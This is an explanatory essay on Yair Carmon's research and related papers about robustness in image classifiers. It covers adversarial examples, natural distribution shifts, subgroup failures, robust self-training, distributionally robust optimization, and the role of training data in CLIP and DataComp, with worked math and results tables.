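# What Yair Carmon's research implies about data, robustness and generalization for AI safety

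## What does Carmon's work on robustness study?

In machine learning, robustness is how well a trained model keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from its training examples. A model can do well on a standard test and still fail on photographs from a new camera, or on an image altered to fool it. Researchers have tried to improve robustness by redesigning models, changing the training procedure and collecting different data. Yair Carmon, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, has co-written influential papers on all these approaches. One simple reading of them is that training data shapes robustness more than model design or special training methods do.

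Carmon finished his PhD at Stanford in 2020, under John Duchi and Aaron Sidford, and took up his post in Israel the same year, according to his Tel Aviv University staff profile, *Dr. Yair Carmon*. On his home page, he says he currently focuses on making machine learning and optimization algorithms "robust and reliable", and that he likes "understanding (and getting around) fundamental limits". In the abstract of a talk from his doctoral years, *Fundamental limits of modern machine learning and how to get around them*, he identifies one such limit as the large amount of data a model needs before it can withstand deliberate attack. "Carmon's work" is shorthand here, since every paper discussed has between four and 34 authors.

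Neither Carmon's home page nor his Tel Aviv University profiles include a statement on AI risk, safety or governance. But some of his research has been supported by Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker whose causes include risks from advanced AI. It funded the work in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), and the acknowledgements in *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) list a research gift from it, alongside support from Google, Microsoft and others. It also supported Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, two of Carmon's coauthors on *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). Carmon himself held a Stanford fellowship at the time, and in 2021 the Blavatnik family's foundation and Yandex supported him. The acknowledgements are therefore evidence of what a funder considered worth supporting, but hardly of Carmon's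 own views on AI risk.

### Three ways for a classifier to fail

The models in these papers are mostly classifiers: functions that take an input, such as an image, and return a label, such as "cat". Training starts from examples with known labels. The ordinary method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters w with the lowest average loss over the N training examples s₁, …, s_N:

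minimize (1/N) · [ℓ(w; s₁) + … + ℓ(w; s_N)],

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

Researchers then test the model on examples that they kept out of training. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data for the task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source. Miller and colleagues point out that a good ID score certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. The terms become ambiguous when a model was first trained on another collection, which is now standard practice. For example, a network might be trained first on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and then on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark of tiny pictures. Miller and colleagues still call only the CIFAR-10 source "ID", because it supplied the training data for the task.

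An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might get a program that reads house numbers from street photographs to read a 3 as an 8 by changing the brightness of each pixel too little for a person to notice. Carmon and colleagues fix a radius ε and count a test input x with true label y as an error if *any* input x′ within distance ε of x receives a label other than y. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs not counted as errors. In their main test on CIFAR-10, each pixel value may change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. One network that they trained without any defence labelled 96.4 percent of the unaltered test images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

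A *natural shift* is a change in the data that nobody designed to fool the model. Miller and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that has to work in different homes. Each home has different lamps and cupboards. One of their test sets consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at locations that aren't in the training data, so the angle, lighting and background differ. Because there is no attacker, average accuracy on the new source is a sensible measure, whereas a test against an attacker has to consider the worst case for each input.

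The remaining kind of failure, *poor results on a small subgroup*, can occur without any new source of data. For example, a bank might screen loan applications, a case also used in *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022), with a model that is right for 98 percent of applicants in a majority that makes up 95 percent of the data, but for only 40 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 95.1 percent, and ERM can leave this failure in place because it minimizes only the average loss. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) cites concern about subpopulations in high-stakes decisions as its motivation. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set around the training data. Subgroup failures can also become failures under natural shift.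 If the bank opens a branch where nearly all applicants come from the small group, the same model will be wrong more often than right there.

Evidence about one of these failures does not automatically apply to another. Miller and colleagues note that empirical risk minimization usually gives little or no protection against adversarial examples, yet across several natural distribution shifts, models trained this way have out-of-distribution accuracy that rises predictably with their in-distribution accuracy.

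### A toy model that three of the papers share

Three of the papers reason about these failures in one small mathematical setting, which Carmon and colleagues took over from a 2018 paper by Ludwig Schmidt and others. A fair coin decides the label y, either +1 or −1. The input x is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on y·μ:

x | y ~ N(y·μ, σ²I).

Inputs with label +1 form a cloud around the signal vector μ, and inputs with label −1 form a cloud around −μ. The variance σ² sets how widely each cloud spreads. The identity matrix I means the noise is equally large in every coordinate and independent across coordinates.

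A linear classifier is a vector θ with one weight per coordinate. It answers +1 if the weighted sum θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise, so it is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity is itself Gaussian, with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ|θ|, where |θ| is the length of the weight vector. Hence

accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ|θ|) ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Doubling every weight has no effect because |θ| doubles too, so only the direction of θ matters. The best direction is that of μ.

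In an example with two coordinates, μ = (1, 1) and σ = 1, equal weights θ = (1, 1) give θ·μ = 2 and |θ| = √2, so the ratio is 1.41 and the accuracy is 92.1 percent. Weights of (1, 0), which leave out the second coordinate, give a ratio of 1 and an accuracy of 84.1 percent.

Each failure corresponds to a small change in the formula. An attacker who can move every coordinate by up to ε pushes each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the numerator by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.5 and equal weights, the numerator falls from 2 to 1. For natural shifts, Miller and colleagues change the mean μ and the noise level σ; a worse camera, for example, might raise σ to 1.5. Wald and colleagues split the signal into a core part, which relates to the label in the same way everywhere, and a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere.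 The spurious feature's strength can vary from +1 to −1 between hospitals or groups of people. If the second coordinate is the spurious one and points the wrong way in a small group, then μ = (1, −1) for that group.

| Weights | Unaltered data | Attack, ε = 0.5 | Noisier camera, σ = 1.5 | Group with reversed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 92.1% | 76.0% | 82.7% | 50.0% |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |

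Equal weights are more accurate under the attack and with the noisier camera, as they are on unaltered data, but they do no better than chance in the group with the reversed feature. If that group makes up a tenth of the data, equal weights still average 87.9 percent accuracy, compared with 84.1 percent for the weights that are equally accurate in every group. Anyone who chooses between the two by average accuracy will therefore pick the weights that perform at chance in the reversed-feature group.

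So far μ has been known, but a learner has to estimate it. The simplest way is to average y·x over n labelled examples. Each coordinate of the estimate then has random error with variance σ²/n, so the total squared error over d coordinates is about dσ²/n, which can be large in high dimensions. Suppose the squared length of μ is still 2 and σ is still 1, but the signal is spread over 10,000 coordinates. With ten examples, the squared error is about 1,000, far larger than the squared length of μ, and accuracy is around 52 or 53 percent. With 10,000 examples, the squared error is about 1 and accuracy is close to 88 percent. The form of the classifier and the learning rule are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from having more data.

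The toy model cannot test whether data matters more than architecture, because a linear classifier is already optimal for separating two round clouds of data points and a better architecture could not improve on it. Miller and colleagues say they did not want a general model of real images, only one rich enough to show some of the same behaviour. Wald and colleagues rely on the toy model more heavily, because they believe a learning rule that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a messier one. That is a reasonable guess, but a failure in the toy model shows only that the rule is not guaranteed to work in every case, not how often it fails in practice.

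### What "data matters most" could mean

A passage in *Accuracy on the Line* comes close to the simple reading that data matters most. Miller and colleagues suggest that changes of architecture "may not affect the gap" between ID and OOD performance, while better pretraining datasets "can at least sometimes reduce this gap". They call these implications conditional and ask for more research. The passage also covers only natural shifts and compares data only with architecture. The claim that data matters most is broader, and it combines three claims that can be tested separately.

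To compare the effects of data and architecture on robustness, researchers hold the training data fixed and change the model, then do the reverse. A better network may be more accurate on data from a new source simply because it is more accurate everywhere, so a more precise test of robustness is whether its accuracy there is higher than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. The main evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern vision networks, and found that on many shifts the two accuracies follow one linear trend across models.

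*Data against training method.* Now the data stay fixed and the loss or the algorithm changes. Three papers bear on this:

- Carmon and colleagues add unlabelled images to a training method built to resist attacks.
- Levy and colleagues make DRO cheap enough to run on large datasets and compare it with ERM.
- Wald and colleagues prove that, in some settings, every method that fits all its training examples with a clear margin fails, although another method succeeds with the same data.

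The theorem by Wald and colleagues is awkward for the simple reading, since the data are identical and the method decides the outcome.

Adding more examples from the same source and adding examples from a different or cleaner source are different remedies that require different resources. Gadre and colleagues keep the training code and computing budget fixed while varying the dataset, and they find that a smaller, strictly filtered set can work better than the larger pool it came from. Miller and colleagues also train on random subsets containing 1 to 80 percent of CIFAR-10, which changes the amount of data but not the kind.

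Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Gadre and colleagues fix the network at each level of computing budget, so their main comparisons show which datasets work better but not whether data matters more than architecture. Carmon and colleagues likewise used a single network design, Wide ResNet 28-10, for their main CIFAR-10 experiments. Their defended models also combine extra data with a special training method, and measuring how much each contributes to the gain requires further comparisons.

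## Can a better training method replace better data?

One can see how much the extra images and the special training method each contributed by comparing Carmon and colleagues' defended models, which had both, with models that had only one.

### Robust self-training

The method, *robust self-training*, starts from a set of labelled images and a larger set of unlabelled ones:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
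2. Use this classifier to guess a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new classifier on all the images, guessed labels included, with a loss that also penalizes instability under attack.

The loss in step 3 closely follows TRADES, a 2019 method by Zhang and others:

robust loss = ordinary loss + β · (largest change in the prediction when x moves by at most ε).

The number β sets the weight of the stability term. The training program approximates the largest change by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that shifts the prediction most. The stability term contains no label, since a prediction can be stable or unstable whatever the right answer is, and this makes unlabelled images useful here.

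Carmon and colleagues prove that the idea works in the Gaussian model. They scale the model so that the signal μ has a typical size of 1 in each coordinate and n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary classifier to get at least two thirds of unaltered inputs right. Robust learning takes about ε²·√(d/n₀) times as many examples. If an attacker can shift each coordinate by ε = 0.1 and d/n₀ is 10⁸, that factor is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. A learner that needs 100 examples for ordinary accuracy would then need around 10,000 for robustness.

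That figure leaves out large constants and logarithms. The lower bound, from the 2018 paper by Schmidt and others, divides the factor by 8·log d. With 10¹⁰ coordinates the divisor is about 184, so the bound doesn't rule out robust learning from 100 examples. If d/n₀ is 10¹² instead, the factor is 10,000, and the bound implies that a robust learner needs almost 39n₀ examples.

Carmon and colleagues show that the extra examples need no labels. The learner can guess the labels, and wrong guesses do surprisingly little harm. If two thirds of the guessed labels are right, the average of (guessed label)·x tends towards ⅔μ − ⅓μ = ⅓μ. This is shorter than μ but points the same way, and a linear classifier needs only the direction. But the paper's guarantee has a larger constant, requiring 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding guarantee requires labelled ones. If half of the unlabelled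 examples contain no signal, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and therefore four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Carmon and his coauthors added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a separate classifier to pick 50,000 likely images for each class. The added images were therefore far from a random sample.

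| Training | Extra images | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The training method mattered more than the extra images, but neither was enough alone. Robust accuracy was 7 points lower without the extra images. It fell to zero when the classifier was trained on the same images without the robust loss, although that classifier was the most accurate of the three on images that had not been attacked.

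When training used a robust loss, new images were hard to replace. Cutout and AutoAugment, two popular ways of making variants of existing pictures, gave essentially no improvement. Labels were easier to do without, since 8,000 of them, combined with the 500,000 unlabelled images, were enough to beat robust training on all 50,000 labelled images. Extra images also had diminishing returns. Adding 100,000 gave about half the gain of adding 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make this trend hard to judge.

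They measured the value of labels more directly on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. It has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. Robust training reached 75.3 percent on the core set alone, 86.0 percent with the extra images unlabelled, and 86.4 percent with their true labels. Nearly all of the 11-point gain therefore came from the extra images rather than their labels.

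### CIFAR-10 robustness since 2019

Published robustness figures tend to fall when someone else attacks the model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications in almost all cases. Under AutoAttack, the robust self-training model drops to 59.5 percent and TRADES to 53.1 percent, so robust self-training still leads by 6.4 points.

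As of April 2026, the leaderboard's best result was 73.7 percent. Progress has slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models for this test, none of them newer than 2024. These models are also still less accurate on unaltered images, averaging 12 points below the best undefended model and nearly 8 points below undefended models with the same or a similar architecture.

Most of the top entries use images from a generative model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares results with different numbers of generated images. It also tests a change to the training method, which pushes the classifier's internal representation of an image towards the image generator's.

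| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy | With the changed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Adding images is associated with larger gains than using the new method. The comparison isn't clean, because the runs with more images also lasted longer. Those with 20 million images were six times as long as those with 1 million. But doubling the length of a run with 1 million images added only 0.6 points, so training time probably explains a small part of the difference.

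The image generator in this approach learned only from CIFAR-10, with no additional real photographs. Someone with only the original 50,000 pictures can gain more than ten points by training a generator on them and then training a classifier on its output. In that sense, the table also shows a method replacing better data, at least data that somebody would have had to collect.

Larger networks also tend to be more robust. RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), all trained with 100 million generated images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, reaches 58.5 percent robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 63.4 and a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 66.1. The 7.6-point difference between the smallest and largest is about the same as the gain Carmon and colleagues got from half a million extra images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial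 Robustness* (2025) cites similar evidence from ImageNet, where larger models generally have higher robust accuracy.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who hold the 73.7 percent record, tried to measure these effects together. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

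loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and poorer images raise both B and E. With good images, the best use of a growing computing budget is to increase N and D at about the same rate. With the poorest images, most of the growth should go into the model. Data quality therefore affects how much a bigger network is worth, which makes it hard to rank data and architecture in general.

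Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent. They estimate that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. They conclude that the field needs more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

Part of the accuracy ceiling seems to come from the test rather than the models. Three members of the research team, along with GPT-4, reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. The model scores 79.5 percent on the remaining test images. This is a rough estimate because there were only three human judges, all from the team.

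### Reweighting the examples already there

Levy and colleagues leave the dataset alone and change how much each example counts. One of their versions of distributionally robust optimization minimizes the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss on the worst-off fraction α of the data. Formally, it is the largest possible value of

q₁ℓ₁ + … + q_Nℓ_N,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and the weights qᵢ are non-negative, sum to 1 and never exceed 1/(αN).

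Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 2 and 3 on ten examples, for an average of 0.7. If α is 0.2, no example can get a weight above 0.5, so the worst-case weighting puts 0.5 on each of the two largest losses, and CVaR is 2.5. If α is 0.25, the limit is 0.4. The two largest losses then get 0.4 each and the next largest gets the remaining 0.2, for a CVaR of 2.08. A second model with a loss of 0.9 on every example has a worse average but a better CVaR, since both are 0.9. Empirical risk minimization would therefore pick the first model, while minimizing CVaR would pick the second.

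All the weight stays on examples in the training set. This is also true of the paper's other version, which limits how far the weights as a whole may stray from equal. If a wildlife dataset has ten photographs taken in snow, DRO can give them more weight, but if it has none, there is nothing to reweight. DRO can therefore help with cases that are rare in the training data, but not directly with cases that are missing from it.

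An exact training step would require computing the loss on every example in the dataset, because any of them might belong to the worst fraction. Levy and colleagues instead find the worst cases within a small random batch. This slightly underestimates the true CVaR, but the error shrinks as the batch grows, and in most of their experiments it had little effect with batches of more than ten examples. Reaching nearly the same solution with full passes over the data took 9 to 36 times as much computation.

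They tested the method on a mixture of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones. Compared with ordinary training, DRO lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5 to 27 percent with little effect on the average loss. Accuracy in that subgroup improved only slightly, so the lower loss came mostly from the model giving more probability to the right answer.

The tradeoff was clearer on ImageNet, where DRO raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 points but lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. The gain in those ten classes adds only 0.04 points to the average over a thousand classes, so the other 990 must have lost slightly more than a point each on average. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm mistakes in those ten classes cause. Both experiments used DRO to train only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, so the results provide little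 evidence about training a whole network this way.

### When fitting every example rules out robustness

Reweighting has a further problem in large models. Once a model fits every training example, all the losses can be close to zero, and no group stands out as badly served. Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result about such interpolating classifiers. They use the version of the Gaussian model with a core signal μ_c and a spurious one μ_s:

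x | y ~ N(y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s, σ²I).

The two signals are at right angles. The strength of the spurious signal, θ, lies between −1 and 1 and differs between hospitals. The training set has N₁ examples from a hospital with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ from a hospital with a different value, θ₂, and each example is marked with its hospital. The robust error is the error rate at the worst θ. Interpolation here means classifying every training example correctly with at least a small margin.

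The theorem says that for suitable signal strengths, noise and number of coordinates, three things hold, each with a probability of at least 99 percent:

- A two-stage method finds a classifier whose robust error is below any target chosen in advance.
- Interpolation is easy, since the plain average of y·x over the training data achieves it.
- Any classifier that a method learns from these data and that interpolates has a robust error of at least one half, no better than a coin toss.

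This happens because there are far more coordinates than examples. The noise in any two examples is then almost at right angles, so a classifier can hardly fit one example by learning from the others and has to include some of that example itself. Each example from the first hospital also brings a copy of μ_s.

Suppose there are 800 examples with θ = 1 and 100 with θ = 0, all weighted equally. Apart from noise, they add up to 900μ_c + 800μ_s. If μ_s is twice as long as μ_c, the average score for the correct label in a new hospital is proportional to 900 + 3,200θ. Once θ falls below about −0.28, the classifier is wrong more often than right.

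In this setting, μ_c itself is a robust classifier that fits all the training data, but no method can reliably tell it apart from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

The two-stage method avoids this problem because its last step fits only two numbers, too few to overfit to individual examples. The first stage uses half of the data to build one classifier per hospital, roughly w₁ = μ_c + μ_s and w₂ = μ_c + θ₂μ_s. The second stage uses the other half to choose a combination v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ that gives positive examples the same average score in both hospitals. Only a combination without μ_s can do this. For instance, if θ₂ is −0.5, half of w₁ plus all of w₂ gives 1.5μ_c.

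Wald and colleagues also tried the method on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious feature. They wanted the classifier to miss positives at a similar rate on both backgrounds. An ordinary penalty for unequal rates worked until the classifier had about 1,000 features, enough to fit all the training data. The two-stage method reduced the gap between the two rates regardless of the number of features, but only by about 20 percent on average.

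The theorem is a counterexample to the claim that data alone decides robustness, but the make-up of the data still matters. The theorem doesn't apply if the spurious feature is reversed strongly enough in the second hospital. With 800 and 100 examples, it applies only if θ₂ is above about −0.04. Examples from a hospital where the feature is clearly reversed might therefore make an interpolating method robust too.

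The result is proved only for linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues believe that it extends to non-linear ones, but they leave the proof to future work, and their Waterbirds models were also linear, using features from a fixed network. Their simulations offer some support, since five existing methods for removing spurious features, including a form of DRO, lost their advantage over ordinary training as they began to interpolate. In the proof's bad cases, the number of coordinates grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. The theorem does not cover networks that never fit all of their training examples.

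## Does training data decide how models cope with natural shifts?

The training method greatly affected how well models handled attacks and spurious features. For natural shifts, the evidence favours training data more strongly, and much of that evidence comes from the scatter plots in *Accuracy on the Line*.

Miller and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical.

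Both axes use a *probit* scale, which places an accuracy a at Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the first section. The scale stretches the ends, so the step from 98 to 99 percent is about eleven times as long as the step from 50 to 51.

On these axes the points often form a nearly straight line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

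| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a re-creation | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos only | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

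Using a larger network, different tuning or longer training moved models along the line relating ID and OOD accuracy, but not off it. Changing the number of CIFAR-10 training images had the same effect. More data of the same kind therefore acted much like a better architecture, raising OOD accuracy only as much as the line predicted from the gain in ID accuracy.

### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in the Gaussian model from the first section. At the new source, the signal becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise level becomes γσ. Putting these into the accuracy formula for a linear classifier θ gives

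Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/|θ|).

The last term measures how far the random part of the shift points along the classifier's weights. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero. With 100,000 coordinates, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, it stays below 0.005 with 95 percent probability. The remaining terms give a straight line with slope α/γ.

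With a slope of 0.7, ID accuracies of 80, 95 and 99 percent become OOD accuracies of about 72, 87.5 and 95 percent. The most accurate model is still the best choice, but it makes about five times as many errors on data from the new source as on data from the old one.

The theorem requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows the weights can point Δ directly against them, which makes the last term −0.5 in this example. The classifier with 80 percent ID accuracy then drops to about 54 percent instead of 72. Pretraining can also break the independence condition, but in a way that helps the classifier. Data from another source may contain information about Δ, and in this theoretical model that information can lift the classifier above the line.

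The linear trend between accuracy on original and shifted test data can also break down when the added noise has a different covariance from the images. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images. In the version of the Gaussian model where the noise covariance also differs from the data's, penalizing large weights improves robustness, so a training method can help even without an attacker.

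### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy. *Effective robustness* is

ρ = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the linear trend predicts from ID accuracy.

For example, suppose one model scores 80 percent ID and 75 percent OOD, and another scores 90 and 76. The line with slope 0.7 predicts OOD accuracies of about 72 and 81.5 percent. The first model therefore has an effective robustness of about 3 points and the second about −5.5, although the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

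Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them with a robustness intervention such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. Only training on more diverse data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small, at 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Two networks that used the same 300 million Google images scored +1.1 and −0.2, so a larger collection did not guarantee a gain.

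A few interventions did help on particular shifts. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of labelling neighbouring video frames consistently. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than ordinary ResNet-50 models, so their higher effective robustness was no practical gain. Taori and colleagues expected that progress would probably need new algorithms, since larger datasets were bringing diminishing returns.

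*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialized methods for training on several sources, using seven datasets, and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) performed as well as the best of them.

### When pretraining helps, and when it doesn't

Miller and colleagues also took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them by continuing training on data for the task. On satellite images and CIFAR-10.2, both accuracies rose but the models stayed on the old line. On wildlife photographs, the models formed a new line. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which would help when a camera is in an unfamiliar position. Satellites always look down, so that variety would help less. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they found that weight decay, a training setting,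 also affected the wildlife trend.

Fine-tuning seems to remove some of the benefit of pretraining. ImageNet networks that labelled CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 did not fall on the line, and had a smaller gap between their accuracies on the original and re-created test sets. Networks with the same pretraining fell on the line once they were fine-tuned.

The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy fails badly on tumour detection. The task is to tell whether a small patch of breast tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD test uses slides from a hospital that isn't in the training data. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Among models with 95 percent ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

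Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the new hospital's results more predictable. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the same images, greatly reduced the spread in those results but did not eliminate it. On this task, changing the training procedure reduced the spread more than pretraining on a large outside dataset did.

### What made CLIP robust

The largest gain in effective robustness came in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions from the web. It can classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the task, by comparing the image with a written description of each class. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP loses about 6.

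CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its robustness to natural shifts was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes: the number of images, their source, the captions, the written class descriptions and the loss function.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether learning from captions makes models more robust. It recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then compared a network trained on those captions with one that had the same image encoder but was trained on the usual class labels. Both did about as well on shifted data as ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy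 but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

They also ran the reverse experiment, which kept a more varied set of 15 million Flickr images but used almost no language. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one class name. Its accuracy was 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the ImageNet line.

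Changing the written descriptions or the loss function had little effect. To rule out the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets stay on the line. They concluded that the training distribution was the main cause.

This is strong evidence about images of different origins, but the experiments were much smaller than CLIP's training run on 400 million image-text pairs. They also don't isolate the effect of diversity, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in other ways. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

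CLIP may cope with many "shifted" images partly because it saw similar ones in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes CLIP models trained on subsets of LAION, a public collection of web images, that contained only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings. Models trained on one kind generalized to the other about as poorly as ImageNet models do. A web collection that includes drawings can therefore make a model robust to drawings without making it any better at generalizing to kinds of images it has never seen.

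### Changing the data and fixing the model

In DataComp, a benchmark by Gadre and colleagues, participants train the same CLIP model and vary only the dataset. At the largest scale, they choose from 12.8 billion image–caption pairs. Training always processes 12.8 billion examples, so a set of 1.4 billion pairs is repeated about nine times.

| Pairs kept | Number | ImageNet | Six shifted sets | Gap |
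|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% | 11.1 |
| LAION-2B's filter | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% | 11.8 |
| Best 30% by match between image and caption | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% | 10.9 |
| As above, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% | 11.3 |

Better filtering raised both accuracies by almost 7 points, but the gap between them hardly changed. Gadre and colleagues also found that CLIP models trained on this pool are more robust than models trained on ImageNet. These results suggest that training on web images instead of ImageNet lifts a model above the ImageNet line, and that filtering the web images mainly makes it more accurate everywhere. The best filter also favours images like those in ImageNet, so some of its gain on ImageNet comes from that selection.

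DataComp fixes the architecture at each compute budget, so it cannot show that data matters more than architecture. Gadre and colleagues repeated the comparison with two smaller networks, and their dataset again beat LAION-2B and OpenAI's original CLIP data. This makes the ranking of the datasets more credible, but it does not show how much architecture matters.

A comparison with earlier CLIP models comes closer. A ViT-L/14 network trained on LAION-2B, which contains 2.3 billion pairs, reaches 73.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Switching to the DataComp set, with the same network and computing budget, raises accuracy by 6.1 points to 79.2 percent. Keeping LAION-2B but using a larger network, ViT-g/14, and 2.6 times as many training examples raises it by 5.4 points to 78.5 percent. That is a similar gain, but it takes nine times as much computation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect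 of network size from that of training time, and both networks are vision transformers. It also concerns ImageNet accuracy rather than effective robustness.

Carmon has since worked on letting a model learn the filter. Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, train two networks together:

1. A scoring network gives each image–caption pair in a batch a weight.
2. A reference network takes one training step on the weighted batch.
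3. The program measures the reference network's loss on labelled ImageNet images.
4. It adjusts the scoring network to give more weight to pairs that reduce this loss.

On its own, this filter only matched DataComp's simpler filters. Shechter and Carmon then learned how to combine its scores with eleven others, and let the best pairs appear up to 56 times in training. At DataComp's 128-million-pair scale, the model trained on the resulting dataset scored 40.1 percent on ImageNet. The best earlier dataset gave 38.1 percent when they retrained on the pairs they could still download. On the shifted sets, the two scores were nearly the same, at 31.1 and 31.0 percent.

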